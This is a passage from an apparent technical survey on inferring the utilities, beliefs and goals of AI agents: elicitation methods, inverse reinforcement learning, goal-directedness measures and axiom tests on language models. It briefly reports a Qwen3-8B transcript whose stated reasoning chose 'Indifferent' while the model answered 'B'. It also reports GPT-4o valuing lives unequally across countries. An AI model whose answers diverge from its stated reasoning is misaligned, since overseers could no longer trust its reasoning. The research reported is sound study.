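Once a tester has a utility scale, one more indifference can reveal a probability. The next amount in the square-root agent's chain is 361, so 100, 169, 256 and 361 have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps. If the agent is indifferent between a sure 169 and "361 if it rains, otherwise 100", then 3P(rain) = 1, and its probability for rain is one third. Davidson and colleagues required this probability to be the same whichever amounts they used. This agent should therefore also be indifferent between "361 if it rains, otherwise 169" and "169 if it rains, otherwise 256", because the first gamble is two steps better if it rains and one step worse if it doesn't, and the agent considers rain half as likely as no rain.

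Some methods measure beliefs without measuring utility first. One finds the matching probability, the p at which the agent is indifferent between winning 100 dollars if it rains and winning 100 dollars with a stated chance p. Both options have the same two outcomes, so their utilities cancel and P(rain) = p. This assumes that the agent accepts stated chances and has no special aversion to unknown ones. Measuring the matching probability of no rain as well provides a simple check. If the two are 0.35 and 0.45, they sum to 0.8 instead of 1, so they cannot both be the probabilities of an expected-utility maximiser. The shortfall of 0.2 may reflect the ambiguity aversion seen in Ellsberg's urn.

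A tester can use exchangeable events to measure an agent's beliefs without stating any chances. Two events are exchangeable if the agent is indifferent to swapping the prizes attached to them. Suppose an agent is indifferent between betting that tomorrow's temperature will be below 18 degrees and betting that it will be 18 or higher. Each event then has a probability of one half for the agent. Splitting each half in the same way, say at 14 and 21 degrees, gives four events of probability one quarter. The agent should then be indifferent between betting on "below 14" and on "21 or higher", though no earlier question compared them. The method needs events that the tester can divide finely, so rain, cloud and sun would not be enough.

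#### Scoring rules and curved utility

A proper scoring rule sets payments for a stated probability so that an agent that maximises its expected payment will state its actual probability. The quadratic rule, for example, pays 1 − (1−r)² dollars if it rains and 1 − r² dollars if it doesn't, where r is the stated probability of rain. If the agent's actual probability is p, the derivative of its expected payment with respect to r is 2(p − r), so the expected payment is highest at r = p.

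Curved utility biases the answer. The square-root agent maximises

$$p\sqrt{1-(1-r)^2}+(1-p)\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

If it believes the probability of rain is 0.8, its best report is about 0.74, because a report closer to one half makes the two possible payments more equal. For a belief of 0.2, the best report is about 0.26. These two reports sum to 1, so a negation check would miss this bias too.

A tester who has measured the agent's utility for money can correct for its curvature. Alternatively, the tester can reward the agent with chances of winning a fixed prize. An expected-utility maximiser values such a chance in proportion to the probability of winning, however curved its utility for money, so it again does best by reporting its beliefs honestly. This method again assumes that the agent takes stated probabilities at face value.

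### What changes for a learned agent

Wakker and Deneffe's subjects needed about 20 minutes for a short series of questions. A tester can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times in fresh conversations and estimate the amount at which it would choose each option half the time. Repeating each step of a trade-off chain before moving on reduces the errors that accumulate along the chain. Averaging 25 independent repetitions cuts the random error to a fifth of that in a single answer. Repetition does not remove a consistent habit such as preferring round numbers, and a model may split its choices evenly for reasons other than indifference.

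Resetting the memory makes redundant questions more informative. The people in the life-duration experiment could see their earlier answers, and a language model that sees its own could continue the number pattern without weighing the gambles. For example, a model that always adds 50 to the last amount would answer 150, 200 and 250, just like an agent whose utility is proportional to money. Raising the larger side payoff from 9 to 36 dollars would distinguish the two. An agent that weighs the gambles should ask for more in return for giving up the larger payoff, and the square-root agent's first answer would rise from 169 to 256. If the model still answers 150, it is ignoring the payoffs and its answers do not measure a utility.

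Payment is a harder problem. In 1942, the economists Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected to an experiment with imaginary goods, arguing that a satisfactory experiment needs real reactions to real stimuli. A tester can describe the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rule to a language model, but if no offer or ticket ever changes what the model gets, the rule gives it no incentive to state its true valuation. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* that simulated incentives are hard to make credible. Experiments on people also rely on the assumption that more money is better, which is hard to justify for a language model. The trade-off method doesn't solve this, because it too needs the model to treat the described amounts as outcomes it cares about.

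Incentives are more natural for a reinforcement-learning agent, since its environment can deliver rewards. But if the tester has frozen the agent's parameters, rewards during the test cannot teach it how a payment rule works, and it may never have encountered such a rule in training. Training it on the rule would give it an incentive to name the right price, though a weak one near that price, where mistakes reduce its reward only slightly. A developer could similarly train a language model with rewards from a proper scoring rule. In both cases, the new training would change the agent that the tester is trying to measure.

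#### A test that leaves utility unknown

Yamin and colleagues assume no particular utility in their study of medical diagnosis. They give a model a patient's details and ask for the probability that the patient has a condition. In a separate context, they give it the same details and ask for an action, such as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out or abstaining. Separate contexts prevent the stated probability from influencing the action, as it can when experimenters ask people for both. The researchers know whether the patient has the condition but do not tell the model.

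They then ask whether any expected-utility maximiser could hold the stated probabilities and choose these actions. They allow for random variation in the choices and for systematic distortion of probabilities. Each test is for a different contradiction.

One test checks whether a model's actions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of a condition and diagnoses it in 40 of them. Of those 40, 24 have the condition, compared with 6 of the other 60. The stated probability is calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the model's actions distinguish sick patients from healthy ones better than its probabilities do, so 30% cannot be the belief behind those actions. To measure this discrepancy, Yamin and colleagues predict the model's actions from its stated probabilities, then check how much the prediction improves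 when they add the patient's true condition. They repeat the comparison with the patient's details included, in case the model responds directly to something in the details that also predicts illness.

Testers can also vary the stated probability of a condition and see how the model's actions change. If utilities are fixed, the difference in expected utility between diagnosing the condition and ruling it out moves in one direction as the probability rises. Among cases where the model picks one of these two actions, the share of diagnoses should therefore also move in one direction. If the model can also abstain, this argument requires the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Language models scored poorly on it in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, so a failure here might come from the extra option rather than from the stated probabilities. Testers can avoid this problem by offering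 only two actions.

The remaining test uses several decisions that depend on the same unknown condition. The available actions and their utilities may differ between decisions, but a rational agent should act on the same probability of that condition in all of them. This requirement is close to Savage's P4.

These tests can show that a stated probability is not the belief behind the model's actions, but passing them does not show that it is. Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that chooses its actions at random and independently reports random probabilities. Its actions contain no information about the patient, so it passes the test of whether actions contain information missing from the stated probabilities, even though it does not maximise expected utility.

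## Recovering a reward function from a trained policy

The methods described so far require the agent to answer questions about gambles. But a reinforcement-learning agent may provide only a policy, which determines what it does in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer from a policy the rewards that the agent acts as if it were maximising.

In reinforcement learning, a state is the agent's current situation, not a way the world might turn out, as it is for Savage. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. The reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is

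$$r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots,$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

Suppose an agent chooses at each step which of two rooms, A or B, to be in next. It receives a reward of 1 whenever it chooses B, even if it is already there, and 0 whenever it chooses A. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to choose B at every step, which gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

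This policy shows at most which trajectory the agent ranks first. There are 1,024 possible ten-step trajectories from room A, which form 523,776 pairs. The policy shows the agent's preference in at most 1,023 of these pairs, the ones that include the top-ranked trajectory.

### Axioms for discounted reward

If a tester did know how an agent ranked all trajectories, and all lotteries over them, they could ask whether a Markov reward would produce that ranking. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the exact conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms guarantee a utility function u, but the utility may depend on the whole trajectory, as in Shah's construction. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for lottery A with the step t added at the beginning. The axiom requires that

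$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where ~ means indifference. In terms of utility, this is

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)].$$

Adding the same first step to two trajectories multiplies the difference in their utilities by the discount factor γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, the agent is indifferent to which of two equally likely trajectories the extra step delays.

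Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount function γ, with values from 0 to 1, such that

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every trajectory h, with a utility of 0 for the empty trajectory. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. The discount factor may vary from step to step, and the usual constant discount factor is a special case.

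Two strict choices can contradict the new axiom. If an agent prefers A to B after one first step, it cannot prefer B to A after a different first step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions that violates this condition. We can picture an agent that moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and has to press a different colour in each room. After pressing red it should prefer blue, and after pressing blue it should prefer red.

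The task is to press the red button in one room and the blue button in the other, so two policies are acceptable. No Markov reward expresses this task if the state records only which room the agent is in. If both policies are optimal, then both buttons are optimal in each room, so pressing red in both rooms is optimal too. A Markov reward can express the task if the state also includes the last button pressed.

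Attitudes to risk can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Hard limits can instead produce preferences that violate the independence axiom. Suppose a delivery robot must make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its chance of a crash at or below 1%. It prefers a plan with 5 deliveries and a 1% risk to one with 10 deliveries and a 1.5% risk. If a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays safely at home, both risks halve, so both plans meet the limit and the robot prefers the second.

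Abel and colleagues also give a linear program that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They applied it to batches of 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. That share fell as the policies within a set differed more from each other.

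However, a single policy that always takes the same action in a given state cannot violate these conditions by itself. A version of Shah's construction fits it with a Markov reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

### The zero reward and potential shaping

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal when nothing the agent does affects its return. Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives.

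Watching more agents does not necessarily remove the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers rewards from several imperfect agents, but a constant reward still satisfies its basic constraints. One of its remedies is to choose the reward that gives the observed agents the largest advantage over a policy known or assumed to be much worse. The resulting reward is more useful, but it depends on the tester's judgement of which policy is bad.

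Excluding constant rewards still leaves many others. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that one can assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and change the rewards to

$$r'(s,s')=r(s,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are optimal. This is potential shaping. The table applies it to the two rooms, with a potential of 0 for A and either 10 or −10 for B.

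| Move | Original reward | B has potential 10 | B has potential −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | −8 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 10 |

Always choosing B is the best policy under all three reward functions. Along an endless trajectory, all the potentials cancel except the starting room's, so all returns from the same room change by the same amount. But the rewards suggest different motives. Under the original function, the agent gains from every step it spends in B. Under the second, it gains nothing by staying in B but is penalized for leaving, and under the third, it gets its largest reward for leaving.

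These reward functions disagree about short trajectories. Suppose the agent starts in A and has only two steps. Going to B and back gives a return of 1 under both the original reward and the second version. Staying in A and then going to B gives 0.9 under the original reward and 9 under the second version. A tester could tell the reward functions apart by having the agent choose between these two trajectories, provided nothing followed them. Bowling and colleagues can therefore recover the reward up to scale from preferences over all finite trajectories, but a tester who observes only the policy cannot.

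The ambiguity matters when the discount factor or the environment changes. If the discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.5, an agent with the original reward would still always choose B, but an agent with the third version would always choose A. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note more generally, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, that a reward fitted to an agent's behaviour in one environment may not predict its behaviour in another.

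### What random choices reveal

An agent's choices reveal more about its reward if it sometimes chooses the worse action and its mistakes follow a known rule. Cao and colleagues assume an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. Its action probabilities follow a softmax whose temperature is λ, the weight on that bonus. Each action's score is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With the original rewards and λ = 1, the agent chooses B about 73% of the time in both rooms (log-odds of 1). The zero reward would produce an even split, so it no longer fits.

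The potentials remain unknown, though. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function fits the policy. The two rooms have four unknown rewards, one for each move, but the policy supplies only two independent probabilities, one per room, which leaves two unknowns. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to econometrics, where Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published it in 2002 for models of people's choices over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rewards in situations the agent never reaches are also undetermined.

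Researchers often add a condition, called a normalisation, that selects one reward function from those that fit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains how this gives a unique answer. In the two-room example, setting the reward for every move to A to 0 selects the original rewards, while setting the reward for staying in the same room to 0 selects the second version in the table. Both conditions sound natural, and the agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

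#### Two discount factors

A second discount factor can distinguish the two versions of the rewards. Under the second version, choosing B gives an immediate reward 10 higher than choosing A but leads to a state worth 10 less, so the log-odds of choosing B are 10 − 10γ. The table shows how often the softmax agent would choose B.

| Discount factor | Original reward | B has potential 10 |
|---|---|---|
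| 0.9 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.89 | 73.1% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 99.3% |

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a tester observes two softmax agents with different discount factors or environments. If these differ in the right way, at most one reward function fits both agents, up to an added constant. This condition usually holds if the agents' actions have varied enough effects. When the two settings are similar, as in the middle row of the table, the policies are so alike that small errors in the estimated probabilities lead to large errors in the reward.

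The theorem also provides a test, because sometimes no reward function fits. The log-odds of choosing B may differ between room A and room B, but this difference must be the same at every discount factor. If the log-odds are 1 in both rooms at γ = 0.9, but 1 in room A and 3 in room B at γ = 0.5, the agents cannot both be softmax maximisers of the same rewards.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how to recover a reward function by observing an agent in different environments. Amin and Singh treat ambiguity about the reward's zero and unit as superficial, and try to remove the remaining ambiguity by choosing the environments. If the tester can use any environment, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

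These results are harder to apply to a trained agent. A tester cannot change the discount factor of a policy once its parameters are fixed. A developer could train a second agent with the same reward and a different discount factor, but the two agents might learn to pursue different things. A tester can move the original agent to a new environment, but the methods assume that it will act optimally there or make mistakes only in a specified way. If the agent keeps turning left because that used to lead to the reward, the tester may conclude that it values turning left. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that most earlier results also assume a constant discount factor.

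Recovering a reward function can be harder when other agents are involved. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which a learner tries to infer another player's reward. Observing one fixed pair of policies may not let the learner identify that reward, or even find a substitute that predicts the other player's best responses accurately enough.

### Separating goals from errors

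Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the tester knows how the agent makes mistakes. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward function into a policy. A planner may be competent, biased or perverse. The tester sees only the resulting policy and must infer both parts. At least three explanations fit an agent that always chooses room B:

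| Planner | Reward for choosing B | Reward for choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| Chooses B whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Any reward function fits any policy, since one can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs that policy. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because if a competent planner with reward R explains the agent's behaviour, a planner that does as badly as possible on −R predicts the same behaviour in every environment.

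Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. On this measure, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original because it needs only two extra minus signs. The three explanations in the table are among the simplest possible for any policy, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. These claims hold only for programming languages in which the basic operations are short, which includes most ordinary languages.

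Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be more complicated than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is less convincing for a small trained agent that reliably heads for one room, since the sensible explanation of its behaviour may be very short. Even then, simplicity would not rule out the reversed explanation.

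A mistake about the reward function could lead to a large loss. Suppose an assistant wants to maximise the observed agent's reward but knows only the agent's policy. Whatever the assistant does, its loss would be at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits that policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the tester needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible or what counts as a mistake. People share such assumptions, which is why they often agree about each other's goals. For a learned agent, a tester might assume that further training makes the agent better at getting what it pursues. If training made the agent choose B more often, this assumption would favour the explanation that it seeks B over the explanation that it tries and fails to avoid B. But the tester would need evidence for the assumption from a source other than the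 final policy.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers ask only whether describing a system in terms of goals helps to predict what it does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A device description specifies what the system does in response to each input, while an agent description specifies the function the system optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, based on how well each kind of description predicts its behaviour. The paper illustrates the method with an object moving through a small grid.

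Suppose an object moves on a grid of 25 squares, with four possible moves from each square. Under the agent description, each square is equally likely to be the goal, and only one move from each square leads towards it. Under the device description, the move for each square is set at random. If the object makes ten moves from ten different squares, all towards the same goal, the probability of this behaviour is at least 1/25 under the agent description and 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million, under the device description. If the two descriptions were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now at least 40,000 to 1 in favour of the agent description. But if all ten moves were to the right, a device description that included the rule "always move right" could fit them as well as the agent description does. The result therefore depends on which goals and rules the tester considers, and on how probable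 the tester thought they were beforehand.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, introduces a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a given utility function, the tester considers softmax policies that range from random to optimal, and finds the one that best predicts the system's actions. The score is its advantage over guessing all actions with equal probability, measured on a logarithmic scale. For one choice between two rooms, an agent that always takes the better room scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. An agent that takes the better room 90% of the time scores

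$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}.$$

Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for goals that concern only things the system cannot influence. If the goal is unknown, the tester can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score. The set must exclude utility functions like Shah's, which can fit any policy. MacDermott and colleagues exclude them by allowing only utility functions of certain variables, such as the states, and not of the system's own actions.

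The result can change completely depending on which variables the utility function uses. Suppose an agent switches between two rooms, A and B, at every step. If the utility of each step depends only on which room the agent is in, the same room is the better choice wherever the agent starts. Every softmax policy in the comparison therefore chooses B equally often from both rooms, but this agent chooses B only from A. None of these policies predicts the agent's moves better than guessing, so the agent scores 0. If the tester also allows utility functions that reward switching rooms, the same agent gets the highest possible score.

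*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internal workings. Both measures described here depend on the tester's choices, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge by calling their definition relative. The measures can still be useful, because a tester can fix the set of goals in advance and check whether the best-fitting goal predicts the agent's actions in a new environment better than a simple rule does.

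If the tester assigns the goal, it is easier to measure how well the agent pursues it, but this doesn't recover the agent's own reward function. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores language-model agents on grids by how often they reach an assigned goal and by what share of their moves are optimal. Suppose an agent is six moves from its goal, takes one step away, and then follows a shortest path. It reaches the goal in eight moves, seven of which are optimal, so it scores 100% on the first measure and 87.5% on the second. Neither score shows whether the step away was a mistake or the agent had some other reason to visit that square.

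## Axiom tests on language models' pairwise choices

To study what language models choose when nobody has assigned them a goal, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, for thousands of pairs, and checked whether the answers fit a utility function. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models become more capable. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made graded changes to some of the same outcomes and found that even the most capable models often chose inconsistently.

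### From forced choices to a utility function

The procedure of Mazeika and colleagues has five steps:

1. Write a list of outcomes. Theirs had 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth.
2. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. It must answer with one letter.
3. Ask ten times at a temperature of 1.0, then swap the outcomes and ask again. The share of answers that favour an outcome is its choice probability.
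4. Fit a utility function to the choice probabilities.
5. Use the fitted function to predict the model's majority choice on pairs left out of the fit.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with random pairs, fitted the utilities, and then added pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

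Their utility function is a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution with its own mean m and variance v. To compare x with y, the model divides the gap between their means by the standard deviation of the difference in utility:

$$d=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

The probability of choosing x is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, this probability is about 73%. It exceeds one half exactly when x has the higher mean, so the fitted majority choices are always transitive. Any cycles in the model's actual answers therefore reduce the accuracy of the predictions.

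Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although an appendix lists 33 for most of the experiments. Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose with capability, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted means hardly changed with the sampling temperature and correlated strongly across seven languages and several ways of labelling the options.

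A fitted utility model can be highly accurate whatever the ranking is based on. For example, a language model that always picked the outcome with the longer description would answer decisively and never choose in a cycle, and a Thurstonian fit would predict nearly all its held-out choices.

### Completeness, transitivity and lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence in its choices, meaning how far the choice probabilities were from one half, as a proxy for completeness. More capable models were more confident. But completeness allows ties, so a model that was indifferent between many outcomes would satisfy the axiom and still get a low score. A model without preferences could also get a high score by following a rule such as "pick the longer description".

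The proxy also depends on how one interprets position effects. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over the two orders turns this into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues read as indifference. In their example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000.

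This example does not rule out a missing preference, because a model that could not rank $3,000 against a car might still take $10,000 over the car. Offering $3,100 would be more informative, since an indifferent model should take the money. Mazeika and colleagues also found that averaging over both orders made the utility function fit much better, but the function has no term for position, so averaging should improve the fit whatever causes the position effect.

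One test of transitivity sampled random triples of outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle. The rate fell below 1% for the largest models. Two of the eight possible patterns of choices in a triple are cycles, so a model that tossed a coin for each pair would have a rate of 25%. The low rate is good evidence that these models rank most of the outcomes consistently. But it does not show full compliance, because 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, and 1% of those would be about 207,000 cycles.

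Cycles also matter when language models judge other models' answers. Developers commonly rank models by having a judge compare each one with a single baseline, which relies on the judge's preferences being transitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found non-transitive preferences in language-model judges.

#### Expected utility

In the remaining test, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the comparisons and fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome. They then compared this utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the lottery's prizes. The average gap was smaller for more capable models.

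They repeated the test with implicit lotteries, whose probabilities the model must estimate. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The gap was again smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.68 between the gap and MMLU scores. This gap can come from the model's probability estimates as well as its utilities.

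For a complete and transitive agent, this jointly tests continuity and independence, but it also assumes that choice frequencies measure utility on the right scale. Suppose an agent's majority choices maximise expected utility with u(x) = √x, and its mistakes depend on how close two options are in dollar value. A 50% chance of $100 is worth $25 to this agent. Because utility gaps are inferred from choice frequencies, the fitted utilities follow dollar value. On a scale where $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, the lottery and a sure $25 both get 0.25. The average utility of the prizes is 0.5, so the test shows a gap of 0.25 even though the agent's majority choices satisfy both axioms. The test can also miss violations, because the average gap can be small even when choices between particular lotteries show the Allais pattern.

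#### Exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also used fitted utilities to calculate how models trade off different goods. For each good X, they fitted a curve of the form

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

to the utilities of different quantities N, and then found quantities of two goods with equal utility. If two goods have curves of ln N and ln N + 2.3, for instance, then ten units of the first are worth about one unit of the second. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten lives in the United States. Such a rate depends on the curves being accurate at quantities the model may never have compared directly.

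### Testing the four axioms separately

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tests each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms separately. Models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Example of the task | What counts as a violation | What can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, in both orders | The choice changes with the order, or the model cannot decide | A model with no preference that follows a fixed rule |
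| Transitivity | Compare three actions in pairs, such as a lie that saves a life, the truth that costs one, and silence that costs one | The choices form a cycle | Cycles among actions outside the tested triples |
| Continuity | Choose between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points | The choice switches more than once | An agent that refuses any gamble with a chance of only $10 |
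| Independence | Choose between two lotteries, then again after mixing the same third lottery into both | The preference reverses | An agent with Allais preferences, if one lottery is clearly better |

The continuity test shows how hard it is to test a structural condition with finite data. It checks only whether a model responds consistently to better odds, and an agent can do that while violating continuity. For example, an agent that refuses any chance of getting only $10 violates continuity, because no gamble between $10 and $30 is exactly as good to it as a sure $20. It still passes the test because it switches only once, when the chance of $30 reaches 100%.

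Tak and colleagues' example for independence is also easy. After the mixing, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money to less will choose the first. The Allais choices are a harder test because neither gamble in a pair is better in every respect.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not, across the model families and sizes in the study. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, so they estimated utilities only for reasoning models. Andrews describes the violations that Tak and colleagues found as widespread. Telling a model to act out an emotion, or adding a direction associated with that emotion to its internal activations, made it satisfy the axioms slightly less often.

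The benefit of reasoning is hard to interpret because the continuity and independence prompts told the models to maximise monetary gain. A model that reasons can calculate the expected payouts, $23.40 and $16.70 in the example above, so it may pass because it can follow an instruction and do arithmetic. But in a separate experiment without this instruction, Qwen3-4B with reasoning still switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble's expected payout was higher.

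One transcript shows how a model can give a consistent answer without treating the money as something it will receive. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning that it could not receive money as an AI and that "Indifferent" was probably correct. It also speculated about what the user expected. The reasoning ended with a decision to respond "Indifferent", but the model then answered "B", the $30.

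Tak and colleagues treat a choice that changes with the order of the options as a violation of completeness, whereas Mazeika and colleagues treat it as indifference. The test by Tak and colleagues lets a model answer "Indifferent", so the model has less reason to express indifference by choosing based on position. An order effect might still mean that the model is indifferent but ignores that answer, rather than that its preferences are incomplete.

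They also found that Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. As with Ellsberg's urn, this choice alone is consistent with expected utility, so showing a violation would require a second bet on the opposite result.

### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that exploits cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses money pumps to argue that such preferences are irrational. Suppose an agent prefers the rain bet to the sun bet, the sun bet to a sure 40 dollars, and the sure 40 dollars to the rain bet. It starts with the rain bet, trades it for the 40 dollars, and trades those for the sun bet. It then pays a small fee to exchange the sun bet for the rain bet, which leaves it with its original bet and less money. The trader can then repeat the cycle. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using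 the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) cites this risk as a reason to test AI systems for transitivity.

Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) found that a trader can directly exploit language models by constructing money pumps from their intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that when a model trades on someone's behalf, that person bears the loss.

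A cycle in a model's recorded answers does not guarantee that a money pump will work in a real conversation. If the model made its three choices in separate chats, it might choose differently when all the trades appear in one chat. It could refuse to pay for a bet it has already traded away, or refuse the first trade because it predicts the later offers. A model that has no information about the later offers is less likely to avoid the loss.

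A loss does not prove that preferences are cyclic either. A model that accepts half of all offers at random will also pay fees. To tell the two apart, a tester could offer the same trades in reverse. A model that reliably follows its cyclic preferences would refuse every reversed trade, while a model that accepts at random would lose as much as before.

A low rate of cycles gives limited protection against exploitation, since a trader needs to find only one cycle among options the model can actually trade. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* claims that any next-word predictor must have intransitive preferences when prompted to choose between actions. A cycle rate below 1% is compatible with this claim. But a network trained on the answers of someone who always chose the longer description could learn to do the same, and its choices would never form a cycle. Whether a predictor has intransitive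 preferences therefore seems to depend on its training text as well as its architecture.

### Ladders of improved outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's choices remain consistent when an outcome gets better or worse. They selected outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each. The seven versions form a ladder from worst (tier 1) to best (tier 7), with the original at tier 4. They told Opus 4.6 to vary the quality or magnitude of one property, for example from a poor generator to an excellent one, rather than the number of items.

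After an audit, 100 ladders remained. Each model compared every tier with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder. It saw each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, at a temperature of 0. For each ladder and outside statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, and a model's 3,000 curves require about 420,000 answers. A curve passes if

$$p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_7,$$

where $p_t$ is how often the model chooses tier t over the outside statement. Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity, although it allows ties.

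The reasoning behind this test is similar to that behind the small-improvement test. If a model prefers tier 4 to a statement and prefers tier 5 to tier 4, it should also prefer tier 5 to that statement. The table shows the share of monotone curves for the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
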